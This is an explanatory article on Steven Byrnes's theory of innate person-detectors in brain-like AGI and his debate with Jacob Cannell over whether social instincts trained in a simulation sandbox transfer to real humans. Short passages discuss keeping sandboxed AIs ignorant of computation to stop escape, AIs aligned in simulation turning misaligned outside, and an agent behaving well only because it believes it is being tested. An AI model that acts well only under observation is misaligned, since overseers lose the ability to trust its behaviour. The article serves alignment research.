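# Innate detectors for people in brain-like AI, and whether they fire on both simulated and real humans

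## How innate detectors are meant to give a brain-like AI its social instincts

Brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI that would have roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities and use learning and reward algorithms similar to those of the human brain. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, has spent years studying how such a system might come to care about people. His answer starts with fixed circuits that fire when the senses pick up a face, a voice or some other simple sign of a person. He argues that these circuits underlie human compassion, spite and the wish for approval, and that a designer who understood them could give a machine its own version. His fullest account, *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, first appeared in 2024 and was last revised in May 2026.

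*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) quotes the practical plan, which is to reverse-engineer the innate drives that underlie human social and moral intuitions, "make some edits", and install the result in AGIs. Byrnes does not expect those drives to appear by themselves. High-functioning sociopaths have very unusual social instincts but can still master language, science and elaborate planning, so he concludes that general intelligence does not depend on the usual human social instincts and that a developer could easily leave them out.

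Earlier work proposed similar ideas. In *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (2016), Marblestone, Wayne and Kording asked how simple mechanisms that a genome can specify might help a learner discover what matters in its surroundings. They pointed to a 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman with a crude built-in rule that whatever sets another object moving is probably a hand. The rule gave a learning system many likely examples of hands. Combined with face detection, it then let the system learn where people are looking, since faces tend to turn toward hands. *Toward Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* (2021) outlined a brain-inspired design with face recognition, eye contact, gaze-following and attention to caregivers as built-in reflexes. Byrnes tries to explain the further step from recognizing people to caring about them.

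Today's large language models do not learn this way, and Byrnes doubts that they will scale to general intelligence. An essay in the magazine Asterisk points out that if he is wrong, his model of the brain has little to offer AI safety.

### Two subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain into regions that work at birth and regions that have to learn first. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, a 2022 post that he revised in January 2026, he puts the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum in the second group. He compares them to a neural network with random starting weights, whose outputs are noise until experience adjusts the connections. The genome supplies their learning rules and large-scale wiring, but none of their content. He calls these regions the Learning Subsystem, and they make up more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume.

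Most of the rest of the brain, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. Its circuits, which the genome specifies in detail, handle reflexes, bodily regulation and innate drives, and send reward and error signals to the Learning Subsystem. On this account, a squirrel's cortex and a human cortex run broadly similar algorithms. They learn different things because the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and the human's rewards social standing, much as the same machine-learning program can become good at chess or Go depending on what it is rewarded for.

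This anatomical division is Byrnes's own synthesis of the neuroscience literature, and he is not sure whether it counts as mainstream. Asterisk, which is sympathetic to the theory, calls it "far from validated in its details". Chen and Macosko (2026) offer some support in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*. In recent atlases of cell types in the mouse brain, they found the greatest variety of neuron types in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, while the cortex, striatum and cerebellum largely repeat the same types. One would expect this pattern if the deep regions hold hundreds of special-purpose circuits and the others run a few learning algorithms at large scale. But Chen and Macosko thank Byrnes for inspiring the subsystem concept and for helping during the writing, so their reading of the atlases is not independent of his. A count of cell types also cannot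 show what the cells compute.

The theory also implies that anything useful a newborn does without prior learning must come from the Steering Subsystem. Byrnes cites Blumberg and Adolph, who argued in 2023 that cortical control of eye, face, head and limb movements emerges only after birth. But he is wary of the newborn literature. Researchers have argued for decades over whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue, and he found two respected books that present this imitation as settled fact.

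### The symbol grounding problem

This division makes it hard to explain how an innate circuit could react to a learned concept. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes imagines an acquaintance, Rita, whose remark about politics implies that the listener is stupid. The remark stings, and on his theory a circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem produces the sting. But the listener's understanding of Rita and her remark is a pattern of activity in the cortex, learned during the listener's lifetime from regularities in sensory input. Byrnes pictures the contents of the cortex as an enormous set of unlabeled entries, like "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823". The genome took shape long before Rita existed, so it can't specify which neurons will come to represent her.

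Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem, a term that Asterisk traces to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. A genome can route sounds to one part of the cortex and images to another, but this does not solve the problem. Finding out that Xiu thinks someone is cute involves the same kinds of data as finding out that Fang does, yet the two may call for very different reactions. A learning algorithm is not enough either, because it needs a ground-truth signal that indicates what its output should have been. That leaves the question of where the brain gets such a signal for "Rita thinks I am stupid".

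A programmer would face the same obstacle. Suppose she wants an AI to try to cure Alzheimer's disease. If the AI learns from scratch, it has no concept of Alzheimer's when she writes the reward code. The concept forms later, somewhere inside a large structure that is hard to interpret, so she has no straightforward way to write code that refers to it.

Byrnes thinks social instincts can be grounded even if the cortex learns from scratch, because he sees a way for the Steering Subsystem to get information about the world without going through the cortex. He admits that another possible explanation for these instincts is that the cortex does not learn from scratch, but he thinks this is wrong.

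### A second, cruder sensory processor

A dark blob expanding in the upper part of a mouse's visual field is often a diving bird. Mice have a brainstem circuit that detects such blobs and connects directly to another brainstem circuit that makes the animal run. The genome specifies both circuits, so it can also specify the connection between them. The visual cortex could not do the detector's job, because it may never learn a pattern for expanding dark blobs, and if it does, the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will hold that pattern.

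Byrnes thinks this is why the brain processes vision twice, once in the visual cortex and once in the superior colliculus, a structure at the top of the brainstem. (He is not certain of the exact site; a neighboring nucleus may do some or all of this second processing.) Taste and smell have similar arrangements. Byrnes considers the duplication necessary, though the neuroscientist David Linden has presented it as an example of clumsy evolutionary design. Byrnes would build it into an AGI, with one processor that learns about the world in detail and another that computes a few simple things whose meaning the programmer knows in advance and can connect to a reward.

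These detectors are crude. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* describes them as responding to simple patterns of blobs and motion, far below the standard of a modern image classifier. A circuit that evolved because of venomous spiders will also fire on centipedes and harmless spiders, and it will miss a funny-looking venomous spider that sits still. It does not improve as the animal's understanding grows. Byrnes adds in a footnote that such a circuit must also have triggers unrelated to spiders, including strange images that an ancestor might have met once in a hundred lifetimes. "Spider detector" and "face detector" are therefore loose names for circuits that compute something simpler. The rare triggers might be more common in surroundings unlike those that shaped the circuit.

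### From a face to a reward

Byrnes describes an encounter with a woman he calls Zoe. Her face appears at the edge of the visual field, and an innate detector fires. He thinks nearly all animals have innate detectors for members of their own species, and that humans have them for faces, voices, gait and touch. The detector signals only that a person is probably there, not who she is or what she feels.

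An orienting reflex now turns the eyes and head toward Zoe and forces attention onto the visual input, so a thought about her replaces a daydream. The detector also sets the conspecific flag, an internal signal that the system is attending to a conspecific. Byrnes called this the "thinking of a conspecific" flag in older versions of the paper, but renamed it the "social attention reflex" on April 30, 2026, because he had come to see it more as a fast, involuntary reaction, like a startle, than as a lasting state.

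The flag briefly withdraws attention from the body's own sensations. Ordinarily, the cortex's concepts for stress, pain or pleasure have to agree with what one's own body is feeling. During this short gap they don't, and they settle into whatever best fits the rest of the current thought, which is about Zoe. If she looks stressed, that activates the concept of stress. Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation but cautions that even this name may be an overstatement. It lasts a fraction of a second and may be only a learned association between Zoe and stress.

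The Steering Subsystem still needs a way to read the result. Byrnes proposes a predictor that has learned which concepts in the cortex go with which bodily states, based on moments when a person attends to their own body. He compares it to a linear probe, a simple tool that AI researchers use to find a given concept inside a neural network. The predictor's output goes to a gate that opens only while the conspecific flag is on, so a stress signal that gets through represents someone else's stress. A circuit with no concept of Zoe can therefore receive a signal about her feelings. Other facts about her cannot get through. For example, the Steering Subsystem has no circuit that could use the information that she is looking at a saxophone.

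What Byrnes calls the compassion/spite circuit then turns the reading into a reward or a penalty. It uses two further quantities. One is a friend-or-enemy setting, which can be positive or negative. The other is the momentary jump in physiological arousal that Zoe causes, which reflects how much seems to be at stake in dealing with her. Byrnes draws diagrams and gives no equation, but the diagrams amount roughly to a product:

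reward ≈ arousal × friend-or-enemy setting × apparent pleasure of the other person

When a friend suffers, the setting is positive and the apparent pleasure is negative, so the result is a penalty, which gives the system a motive to make her feel better. When an enemy suffers, both terms are negative, so the result is a reward, which is schadenfreude. A boss's displeasure has more effect than a neighbor's because the boss causes more arousal. Multiplying the terms gives only an approximate result, because Byrnes thinks very high arousal can be unpleasant in itself.

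The same circuit would explain why people want to be liked. The detectors respond strongly to eye contact and a direct "hey", and a person who does either is usually thinking about the recipient. The circuit therefore often rewards the recipient for other people's good feelings about them in particular. Byrnes says he does not necessarily want AGIs to seek status, and a designer would presumably want to remove the schadenfreude too, so his plan could involve considerable edits.

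There is little animal evidence for this last part of the chain. Byrnes mentions experiments in which rats chose the arm of a maze that helped another rat, and others in which rats freed trapped rats only if the two were on friendly terms. He grants that neither result requires his circuit, since rats may simply find the squeak of a happy rat rewarding.

### If the first step fails

If nothing sets the flag, the gate stays closed and this circuit produces no reward or penalty, however much the Learning Subsystem has learned about the person. The AI could then describe someone's agony accurately, but this circuit would give the AI no motive to relieve it.

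*Social drives 1*, Byrnes's 2025 follow-up, describes a human counterpart. Someone who focuses on another person's deformities instead of the face, or who thinks of the person as an automaton, may fail to trigger the flag and so feel no sympathy. People have an incentive to let this happen, since sympathy with a sufferer is unpleasant. Byrnes's examples of the opposite error are concern for the welfare of teddy bears and, in his opinion, the engineer Blake Lemoine's efforts on behalf of LaMDA, a Google language model.

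A brain-like AI could still develop social instincts if one detector were faulty. Byrnes notes that blind people seem to have normal social intuitions, so other senses can evidently make up for not seeing faces. An AI with separate detectors for faces, voices and touch would be similarly protected, though less so if its designers had tuned them all on the same artificial people.

### The learned assessor

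People also shudder when told that a spider is behind them, and they worry about friends in distant cities, although no innate detector is firing. To explain this, Byrnes adds a learned component, which he calls a Thought Assessor or short-term predictor, located mainly in the amygdala and nearby regions. It takes activity in the Learning Subsystem as input and learns to forecast one Steering Subsystem signal, in this case the conspecific flag, with the innate detectors supplying the ground truth. After training, a mere thought of Zoe can set the flag, because the Steering Subsystem can use the forecast as its own signal, which Byrnes calls defer-to-predictor mode. The crude detector has thus linked the Steering Subsystem to a learned concept that the genome could not have specified.

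### How confident Byrnes is

Byrnes says in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* that his confidence falls as the argument goes on. He calls the background (the two subsystems and the symbol grounding problem) "rock-solid in my mind", and he puts the innate detectors and the learned assessors in the same class. He argues that conspecific detectors must exist because almost all animals mate, fight, huddle or care for young in ways they reserve for their own species, which requires some way to recognize its members. He feels "pretty good" about the shifts of attention and the reading of other people's feelings, but describes the compassion/spite circuit and the other specific instincts as much more speculative and "oversimplified at best".

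These are one researcher's judgments of his own theory, and the middle of the chain is still changing. On May 19, 2026, he rewrote the sections from attention to the reading of feelings, partly to correct errors and what he called muddled thinking. He can only guess where in the brain the conspecific flag resides, but he suggests looking for it by locating an innate face detector, tracing where its outputs go, and studying each destination.

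### A childhood in simulation

Instincts of this kind depend on experience. Byrnes treats an AI's upbringing as training data, but in *Two paths forward* he argues that raising an AGI in a loving human family isn't enough to make it safe. On his theory, the family's affection would have little effect on a machine without the right innate circuits. But even a machine with those circuits would have to meet people, or something like people, before its assessors could learn anything about them.

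Those early encounters could take place in a simulation. The AI would grow up in a computer-generated world among simulated people, whose faces and voices come from software even if a human operator sometimes controls them. The developers could observe the result before the AI met any real people. Researchers disagree about whether social instincts developed in a simulation would carry over to the real world.

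Part of that disagreement is about whether the detector will fire on real humans. A circuit that responds to a simple arrangement of dark patches may respond the same way to a rendered face and a real one. But if its designers adjusted it until it worked well on rendered faces, it may rely on some regularity in the rendering that real skin and daylight lack. A detector with loose criteria may instead fire on posters, dolls and other machines as readily as on people.

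The assessor may also learn to respond to simulated figures rather than to people in general. Inside the simulation, the detector fires only when a rendered person is present, so "person" and "figure drawn by this software" predict its signal equally well. Byrnes's sketch of imprinting in geese shows how such a mistake could last. Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a crude detector in the gosling's brain, which even a boot or a box can set off, trains an assessor for "mother". The training then stops permanently, so a gosling that spent those hours with a boot keeps following the boot.

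## The theoretical dispute over simulated and real humans

Byrnes and Jacob Cannell, an entrepreneur who has written on and off about the brain and AI safety since 2010, have debated whether an AI would make this kind of mistake about people. Both expect AGI to work much like a brain, think the cortex and related regions run a general learning algorithm, and would like to write the sources of human altruism into an AI's code. But Cannell expects an AI that learned to care about simulated humans to care about real ones too, while Byrnes thinks nobody can count on that.

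### The exchange

In an online comment thread, the two discussed a case in which an automatic search finds the AI's reward function, instead of developers writing it. The search imitates evolution by trying many reward functions on AIs in a simulation and keeping the ones that do best. Byrnes doubted that this would produce human-like social instincts. Even if it did, he wrote, the AIs would have those instincts toward "the other AGIs in the simulation, and not necessarily towards humans".

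Cannell asked how that could happen. He thought it would take a "strangely specific" detector that separates simulated humans from real ones, plus confidence that there is only one level of simulation. (Otherwise the people outside might be simulated as well, and the AI would have no grounds for treating them differently.)

Byrnes replied that humans have several partly redundant circuits for noticing other humans, and that the outcome is still "messy and under-determined". For example, human social instincts sometimes influence how people treat animals, yet people also run factory farms. He supposed that AIs cooperating in a simulation, with similar power and something to gain from trade, would develop equally messy ways of detecting each other. If developers then used the same reward function to train an AI among humans, the AI might treat humans as members of its own group, as outsiders,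 or as things to which social instincts don't apply. Byrnes had no idea which, and thought it impossible to predict.

Cannell was not persuaded. He thought that if the simulations grew out of modern game technology and contained realistic humans, it would be weird for the AI not to recognize real humans as sapient, because people easily see minds in animals and even in inanimate objects.

Byrnes and Cannell were partly talking about different simulations. Byrnes had in mind a population of AIs, which need not look or sound like people, while Cannell meant realistic human figures. If the simulated AIs look like floating cubes, there is no reason to expect a detector that evolved to find them to fire on a human face. If they look like people in a film, this problem mostly goes away, and the remaining question is whether small differences between rendered and real people matter.

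They also disagreed about how important innate detectors are. Cannell suspected many of them are close to vestigial in humans and mattered more to ancestors with smaller brains and shorter lives. Infants hear so much talk that any competent learning system would form a model of speech without a special circuit. Byrnes thought curiosity needs something to point it at people, since a curious AI could otherwise spend forever studying the colors of pebbles. If Cannell is right, a detector that misses real humans would only slow learning about them. But caring about people is different from learning about them, and Cannell's own explanation of caring relies on crude innate circuits.

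### A detector can fail without representing "simulated"

Suppose the software that draws the simulated humans puts a small square highlight in every eye, and that it draws dolls without one. A detector could then follow any of these rules:

| The detector fires on | Simulated human | Simulated doll | Real human |
|---|---|---|---|
| A face-like arrangement of dark patches | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A square highlight | Yes | No | No |
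| Both together | Yes | No | No |

The two rules that involve the highlight don't refer to simulation, but both miss every real human. Inside the simulation, they work better than the rule that works in reality, because they never classify a doll as a person. A search that penalizes false alarms would therefore select them over that rule. The AI's beliefs about levels of simulation make no difference, because a fixed circuit in the Steering Subsystem responds only to the image.

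So Cannell's objection does not show that such a detector would have to be strangely specific. But the renderer must supply a cue of this kind, and the detector must be able to pick it up. Byrnes's *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022) describes the human face detector as really a detector of three dark blobs in a rough triangle, which happens to fire on faces. A circuit that coarse could not register a tiny highlight, but it should transfer more easily to real faces because it ignores most of the fine texture that separates a rendered face from a photographed one. It would also produce false alarms, since plenty of other things have three dark blobs. Transfer could still fail if light always falls from above in the simulation, because a threshold for "dark" that works there may be wrong for a face lit from below.

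Byrnes's claim that nobody could know in advance is too pessimistic about the detector itself. Before training any AI with a fixed circuit, developers could run the circuit on photographs and recordings of real people and measure its hit rate, the share of people on which it fires. They would have to know which circuit to test, which may be difficult if a search produced it. His claim is more convincing about what the AI would do after the detector fired, since recognizing a being doesn't guarantee treating it well. People who run factory farms, for example, can see that a pig is an animal with feelings.

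This example also weakens Cannell's point that people readily see minds everywhere. The Learning Subsystem recognizes minds, and on Byrnes's theory that recognition does not by itself produce concern. However, Cannell's theory of how recognition and concern become connected makes his expectation of transfer more reasonable than it looks in the thread.

### Proxy matching

He set out that theory in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022). A "simbox" is a simulation sandbox, a sealed virtual world where developers can raise and test AIs. "LOVE" stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment". Cannell thinks an AI that lives among others will learn what they want simply because it has to predict them. The hard part is connecting that knowledge to the AI's own motives, which is the symbol grounding problem again.

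Cannell's solution is proxy matching, or "correlation-guided proxy matching" in full. An old part of the brain contains a crude, fixed circuit for something important, such as a face. A newer part starts out random and gradually learns a much better face circuit of its own. Because both respond to faces, they tend to fire at the same moments, and the brain uses this correlation to find the learned circuit and connect the old one to it. In outline:

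matched circuit = the learned circuit whose firing correlates most strongly with that of the crude circuit

From then on, the old part can use the learned circuit's output and benefit from any later improvement in it. The match has to happen during a limited window in development, and Cannell warns that it depends on early experience staying fairly close to the conditions the old part evolved for.

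The crude circuit can be inaccurate, as long as it fires on faces more than on other patterns. Cannell describes a baby's face detector as not much more than a smiley-face detector. Suppose it responds to half of all faces and to one in a hundred other things. The learned face circuit would still be its best match, provided the baby sees plenty of faces and no single other object causes most of the errors.

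As evidence, Cannell cites mistakes that such a system would be expected to make: imprinting on the wrong object, sexual attraction to pictures and abstract humanoid shapes, and anger at inanimate objects. For empathy, he proposes crude circuits that respond to facial expressions, pupil size, blink rate and tone of voice, and that find the learned representations of other people's emotions. The mistakes fit his theory but don't establish it, since a crude detector without a matching process would make many of the same ones.

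Byrnes considers proxy matching "very much on the right track", leaving aside some details, and his learned assessors do a similar job. The dispute is therefore about which learned concept the crude circuit finds. If it finds something like "a being with goals", real humans could activate that concept as soon as the AI worked out that they had goals, even if they looked odd and the crude circuit never fired on them. If it finds "a figure with this kind of face", real humans would activate the concept only if they had that kind of face. Correlation can't distinguish the two concepts in a simulation where every being with goals has that kind of face.

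Cannell wants the broader concept. His agents would learn to recognize "external agency" in general and then to empower it, which roughly means keeping others' options open. The usual formal measure of empowerment is the mutual information between an agent's actions and its later observations, or how much its choices affect its future. A concept this broad should carry over well to real humans, but it would also cover animals, other AIs and perhaps companies, so an AI that acted on it might give humans no special priority.

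### The cartoon world

Another passage in the same essay is hard to reconcile with easy transfer. Cannell wants agents in a simbox to be unable to work out that they are in one. They would have no words for computation or simulation, and their senses would adapt to the physics of their own world. He writes that an agent raised in a cartoon world could see only a cartoon reality, and would have no more reason to accept our world, "with its strange rendering", than a person would have to accept one with four spatial dimensions.

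If the real world would look that strange to the agent, real people might look strange too. Cannell can answer that he expected transfer from realistic humans, not cartoons. But the simboxes he proposes are often not realistic either. The simplest is a text adventure, which has no faces or voices. The next resembles the block-building game Minecraft, and only the most advanced resemble the film *The Matrix*. He says he is focusing first on the kind of fast, approximate simulation that video games use. *Blog post review* (2022), a critique of the plan on the blog Bayesian Investor, says the biggest concern about simboxes is a lack of computing power for a realistic enough environment.

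The remark can also be read as a claim about what the agent would accept as real. A person can feel sorry for a cartoon character without believing that it exists, and an AI might likewise respond to faces in the real world while doubting that the world is real. But this defense works only if the AI's detectors are separate from its beliefs, and in that case a detector can also miss real humans even if the AI does not believe they differ from simulated ones.

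Byrnes raises a related objection in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*. He argues that keeping AIs ignorant of computation is a great idea for stopping them from escaping but a terrible one for making the simulation resemble reality. Wherever the two differ, the same training might produce aligned AIs in the simulation and misaligned ones outside it. In a reply that Byrnes included in the article, Cannell said that the difference between people born in 0 AD and people born in 2000 seems to matter little for human alignment, and that any useful method should be at least as robust as human brains. He added that the simulation could include stand-ins for technological ideas if necessary.

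That comparison supports him on knowledge and culture. It gives much weaker support on detectors, because people in both periods had the same eyes and ears and met real human faces and voices. A closer parallel would be someone who grew up among rendered figures and then met real people, but history has no such case.

### Where the detector comes from

How likely a detector is to transfer from simulated to real humans depends partly on how developers obtain it. A programmer who writes one by hand, say by specifying three dark blobs in a triangle, bases it on her own idea of what a person looks like. The simulation affects the detector only through settings she adjusts there, such as the threshold for "dark". She knows what it is meant to detect, so she can test it on pictures of real people and correct it.

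The difficulty is knowing what reward function to write. Byrnes once suggested that a full description of the human reward function would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, and Cannell thought that sounded reasonable. But Byrnes expects the social instincts to involve perhaps 30 separate reactions, and he has the impression that Cannell expects about five. Cannell agrees that reverse-engineering and testing these mechanisms in simulations is a big research project.

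An automatic search inside the simulation, as in the comment thread, produces a detector that responds to whatever cues improved the score there, which could include the square highlight. If the simulated AIs exchanged messages in a standard format, the detector could also rely on that format and miss humans, who don't use it. The search would not select against such cues unless developers changed them between runs. Its results are also unlabeled, so somebody would have to find the detector among the other evolved parts of the reward function and work out what it does.

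Cannell suggests a more direct method for AI. Developers would train some early agents, or just their world-models, in a suitable simulation. They would then use tools for inspecting neural networks to find the circuits that represent what other agents want, prune the network down to those circuits, and build them into the next generation of agents as the fixed proxy. This would avoid copying the brain's many innate empathy signals. Cannell points out that evolution could never reuse learned circuits directly in this way.

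A detector from this source might represent the right thing and still fail on real people. The circuit for "what this being wants" takes its input from the early agent's perceptual layers, which were trained entirely on rendered images. Developers would have to copy those layers along with the circuit, or train new ones that feed it in the same way. Otherwise a camera image of a person might never produce the input the circuit needs. Byrnes calls the proposal "a perfectly good idea" and describes his disagreement with Cannell as one where Cannell says maybe it will work and he says maybe it won't. He wants a strong positive reason to expect success, particularly because a learned concept may generalize poorly to situations unlike those the AI learned it in.

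All three methods might take many attempts. *Blog post review* notes that evolution may have taken half a billion years to find the genetic nudges behind human altruism. It says trial and error in simboxes could probably find replacements, but might take an impractical amount of computing power.

### Raising a new agent or moving the old one

In a conversation with a developer interested in building such a sandbox, Byrnes sketched several ways to get from the simulation to the real world. In one, an AI grows up in the simulation and appears to become a nice adult. The developers then switch it off and use the same design for a new AI, which grows up in the real world with a robot body. In another, they keep the adult, tell it its world was a simulation, and open "a portal to the real world".

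If developers reuse only the design, the innate detectors have to fire on real humans from the start. The new AI has no learned concept of a person to make up for a failure, and without the detectors' signals its assessors have nothing to learn from. But it forms its concepts from real people, so how simulated people looked to its predecessor matters little. Byrnes says it isn't obvious to him that realistic 3D graphics are worth having over a simple 2D world in this case. Simple graphics could suffice for the detectors only if developers build or adjust them separately for real cameras and microphones. Otherwise, a detector from a 2D world would probably be the first part of the design to fail.

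If developers move the adult AI from the simulation to the real world, its learned concepts and assessors have to respond to real humans early, while the AI is deciding how to treat the first people it meets. The innate detectors matter mainly for later correction. Byrnes thinks the simulation may need to resemble the real world especially closely under this plan, so that the AI's beliefs and preferences carry over well.

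He also mentions a mixed version, in which a second AI grows up in the simulation knowing what it is, and goes through the portal when it is older. Such an AI could learn from the beginning that there are people outside. But Cannell argues that an agent that thinks its life is a test has a motive to behave well whether or not it cares about anyone, which makes its good behavior harder to interpret.

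Cannell mostly favors reusing the design. He estimates that this would require one final training run outside the sandbox, or possibly less if some learning can carry over. Agents would generally be born and die in the simulation, though he would let a few leave if their promise clearly outweighed the risk. In his most dramatic test, which takes place entirely inside the simulation, an agent that has won supreme power must choose between keeping it and giving up its own life to resurrect everyone else. A generous choice would be encouraging evidence about its motives toward the other simulated agents, but would not show whether its detectors, or its successor's, fire on a real face.

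In *Two paths forward*, Byrnes argues that an AGI which keeps learning will eventually settle into whatever habits suit its innate drives and the real world. He concludes that, as a first approximation, designers who care about the long run should mostly forget about the childhood environment. That makes the detectors' performance on real people crucial under either plan, since they help determine what the AI finds rewarding for the rest of its life. But Byrnes adds that an AGI might take irreversible actions before experience has corrected it, or modify its own code in a way that locks in what it wanted as a child. A transferred adult with good detectors and a mistaken concept of people could therefore recover if it had enough time before either happened.

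### Actors and scripted characters

Byrnes would most like a simulation to show whether the AI cares about people. He considers populating it with trained human actors, who would have to keep the simulation a secret, or with non-player characters, the scripted characters in video games. He is unsure what anyone would learn from non-player characters, because they are very different from people. He says that if an AI without language kept characters without language from falling off a cliff, that might show something about its design, but far less than one would want to know.

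A successful test in simulation would show that the detectors and the motives behind them can work on rendered figures. If a human actor controlled the figure, the test would also cover a real person's timing, conversation and emotional reactions, although the figure's face would still come from the renderer. If the AI heard the actor's unaltered voice, the experiment would also test a voice detector on a real human.

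Cannell suggests using scripted characters to fake large populations in simulated worlds, and he expects future software to make them realistic. He defines these characters as products of the software that predicts what happens next in the simulated world, whereas agents are designed to steer that world. By this definition, scripted characters have no goals of their own. An AI that grew up mostly among them would therefore have little chance to learn the concept of external agency that Cannell wants it to care about, and it might learn to care about something that only looks like agency.

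*Blog post review* assumes that the other agents would be less capable than humans but more capable than today's game characters. It suggests that a small village of them would probably be enough to reveal many kinds of psychopathy, but that testing how the AI treats outsiders would need something bigger. The outsider test matters because Byrnes was partly worried that the AI would treat humans as outsiders. A commenter on the post argued that the agents must be intelligent and humanlike for the test to be useful, and doubted that anyone could achieve this without uploading human minds.

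Actors would solve some of these problems but could make training very slow. In *Two paths forward*, Byrnes considers an AGI that runs 1,000 times faster than a brain and could get through 20 years of experience in a week. Thousands of hours of live conversation would take up most of its training time. He was writing about raising an AGI in a human family, but the same applies to actors. Running copies in parallel, each with a different person, would help. Cannell expects less of a speedup and more parallel copies, perhaps 100 to 1,000 agents on a cluster of 1,000 graphics processors, so he would need many actors. He also thinks human players are risky because they have their own motives, but says some careful human participation may be necessary to get the first AI populations started.

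### Byrnes's position in 2026

Byrnes returned to the problem in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), describing it as getting the AI's "moral circle" right. An AI that leaves humans out of the circle might be as indifferent to them as most people are to bacteria. One that includes too much might divert resources from people to the welfare of teddy bears.

He still thinks the innate detectors settle only the clear cases. They reliably lead people to care about family members and not about bacteria, but many cases in between vary by person and culture. Someone who thinks of bees as automatons may start caring about them after reading a blog post, or because their friends do. He speculates that in the Near East, until around 1300 to 800 BC, realistic images seemed alive to adults and set off their social instincts, which would explain why people fed and dressed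 statues. If so, much the same innate circuits have led to very different reactions to images, and measuring an AI's detectors would not be enough to predict whom it will care about.

His current proposal relies less on simulated humans. Developers would build the detectors with ordinary machine learning, and he is sure that adequate detectors for human speech already exist. The AI would learn by watching large numbers of YouTube videos and by talking with live humans. The human brain's own detectors seem to fire on charismatic animals too, but he would tune the AI's detectors to people specifically. He would rely on people to want animals treated well.

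Training the detectors on recordings of real people would remove much of the worry about rendering. But it would also replace a crude circuit that detects three dark blobs with a modern classifier, which can distinguish people from dolls far better and can also pick up incidental patterns that the cruder circuit would miss. Online video also includes many animated characters, so someone would have to decide whether the detectors should fire on them.

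Byrnes has not settled whether the AI's learned reactions should keep updating after it is deployed. If they do, new technology, perhaps a convincing android, will eventually make the detectors respond in ways the designers did not intend. If they stop, the AI's understanding will keep changing until the old reactions no longer mean what they once did. He finds both options hard to accept, but leans toward letting the updates continue, as they do in people.

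## How a learned assessor takes over the detector's targets

The effect of continuing to update a learned assessor depends on how it learns. Byrnes describes this process in words and diagrams. A simple mathematical version lets us work out how an assessor trained on simulated people would respond to a real person, and how later experience could strengthen or erase that response.

### The learning rule

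An assessor receives a list of features from the world-model, the AI's learned picture of what is going on around it. Each feature is a number that indicates how strongly some pattern is present. Call the list x. The simplest kind of assessor multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

a = w·x

The output a is a forecast of the detector's signal T, which is 1 when the detector fires and 0 when it does not. Byrnes gives 0.3 seconds as an example of how far ahead such a forecast might look in *The "long-term predictor", and TD learning*, a post that he last revised in July 2024. Once the signal arrives, the weights change by

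Δw = ηg(T − a)x

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and g is the attention gate, which is 1 when learning is on and 0 when it is off. The term T − a is the error. If the detector fires and the forecast was too low, the weights of all active features go up, while a feature at 0 keeps its old weight.

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* describes the same kind of correction, in which the difference between the output and the ground-truth signal updates the model. However, Byrnes does not claim that the brain's assessors are linear.

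The rule works by reducing the squared error, (T − a)². Suppose that the detector fires with probability p whenever the features are x. The average squared error is then

p(1 − a)² + (1 − p)a² = (a − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on a, so the error is smallest when a equals p. A linear assessor cannot always match p for every x. An assessor with more capacity, such as a large neural network, will get close to p with enough experience.

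The assessor therefore estimates the probability that the detector will fire, which can differ from the probability that a person is present. If the detector misses everyone who wears a hood, and the world-model has a feature for hoods, the assessor will learn to output 0 for people in hoods. It will likewise learn to output 1 for portraits if the detector fires on every portrait, even though the world-model correctly represents them as paint on canvas. A more powerful assessor copies these mistakes more exactly instead of correcting them.

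### A worked example

An invented example has three features: person-like behavior, such as talking and pursuing goals; a rendered look, shared by everything the simulation's software draws; and a camera look, shared by everything seen through a real camera. All the weights start at 0, and the detector fires on every simulated person.

A simulated person has the features (1, 1, 0). Conduct and rendered look always appear together, so the rule raises their weights equally until they add up to 1, giving (0.5, 0.5, 0). The camera weight stays at 0 because nothing in the simulation has a camera look. A real person has the features (1, 0, 1) and so scores 0.5. Whether that sets the conspecific flag depends on the threshold the designer has chosen.

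If the developers also add rendered trees and furniture, with the features (0, 1, 0) and a target of 0, the weights must become (1, 0, 0) to give simulated people a score of 1 and these objects a score of 0. A real person then scores 1 too. The assessor has learned from the trees and furniture that a rendered look is irrelevant, so the developers did not need to show it any real people.

This result depends on how the world-model divides its input into features. Suppose the second feature is "rendered face" instead of "rendered look". Furniture has no face, so its features are (0, 0, 0) and it has no effect on the weights. Only a rendered face without person-like conduct, such as a doll's, could separate the face feature from the conduct feature. But a detector for three dark blobs also fires on dolls, so the target for dolls is 1. The weights then become (0, 1, 0), and a real person scores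 0. The detector's false alarms have left conduct with no weight, though the detector might work well on real faces.

The same learning rule can thus produce the easy transfer that Cannell expects or the failure that worries Byrnes. The outcome depends on what else is in the simulation, which of those things set off the detector, and which features the world-model has learned.

### Four outcomes with a real person

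When the AI leaves the simulation, its detector may or may not fire on real people, and its assessor may or may not score them high enough to set the flag.

| | Assessor responds | Assessor does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| **Detector fires** | The flag comes on, and the response lasts | The flag comes on, and the assessor learns to respond |
| **Detector is silent** | The flag comes on, but later learning may erase the response | The flag stays off, and nothing corrects it |

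A working detector can correct a bad assessor. If the assessor starts with the weights (0, 1, 0), it gives a real person a score of 0. A real person has two active features, so with η at 0.05 and the gate open, each encounter removes 10 percent of the remaining error. The score reaches 0.65 after 10 encounters and 0.88 after 20. Until then, the AI would react to people in front of it but hardly at all to people it only thinks or hears about, since its reactions to the latter depend on the assessor.

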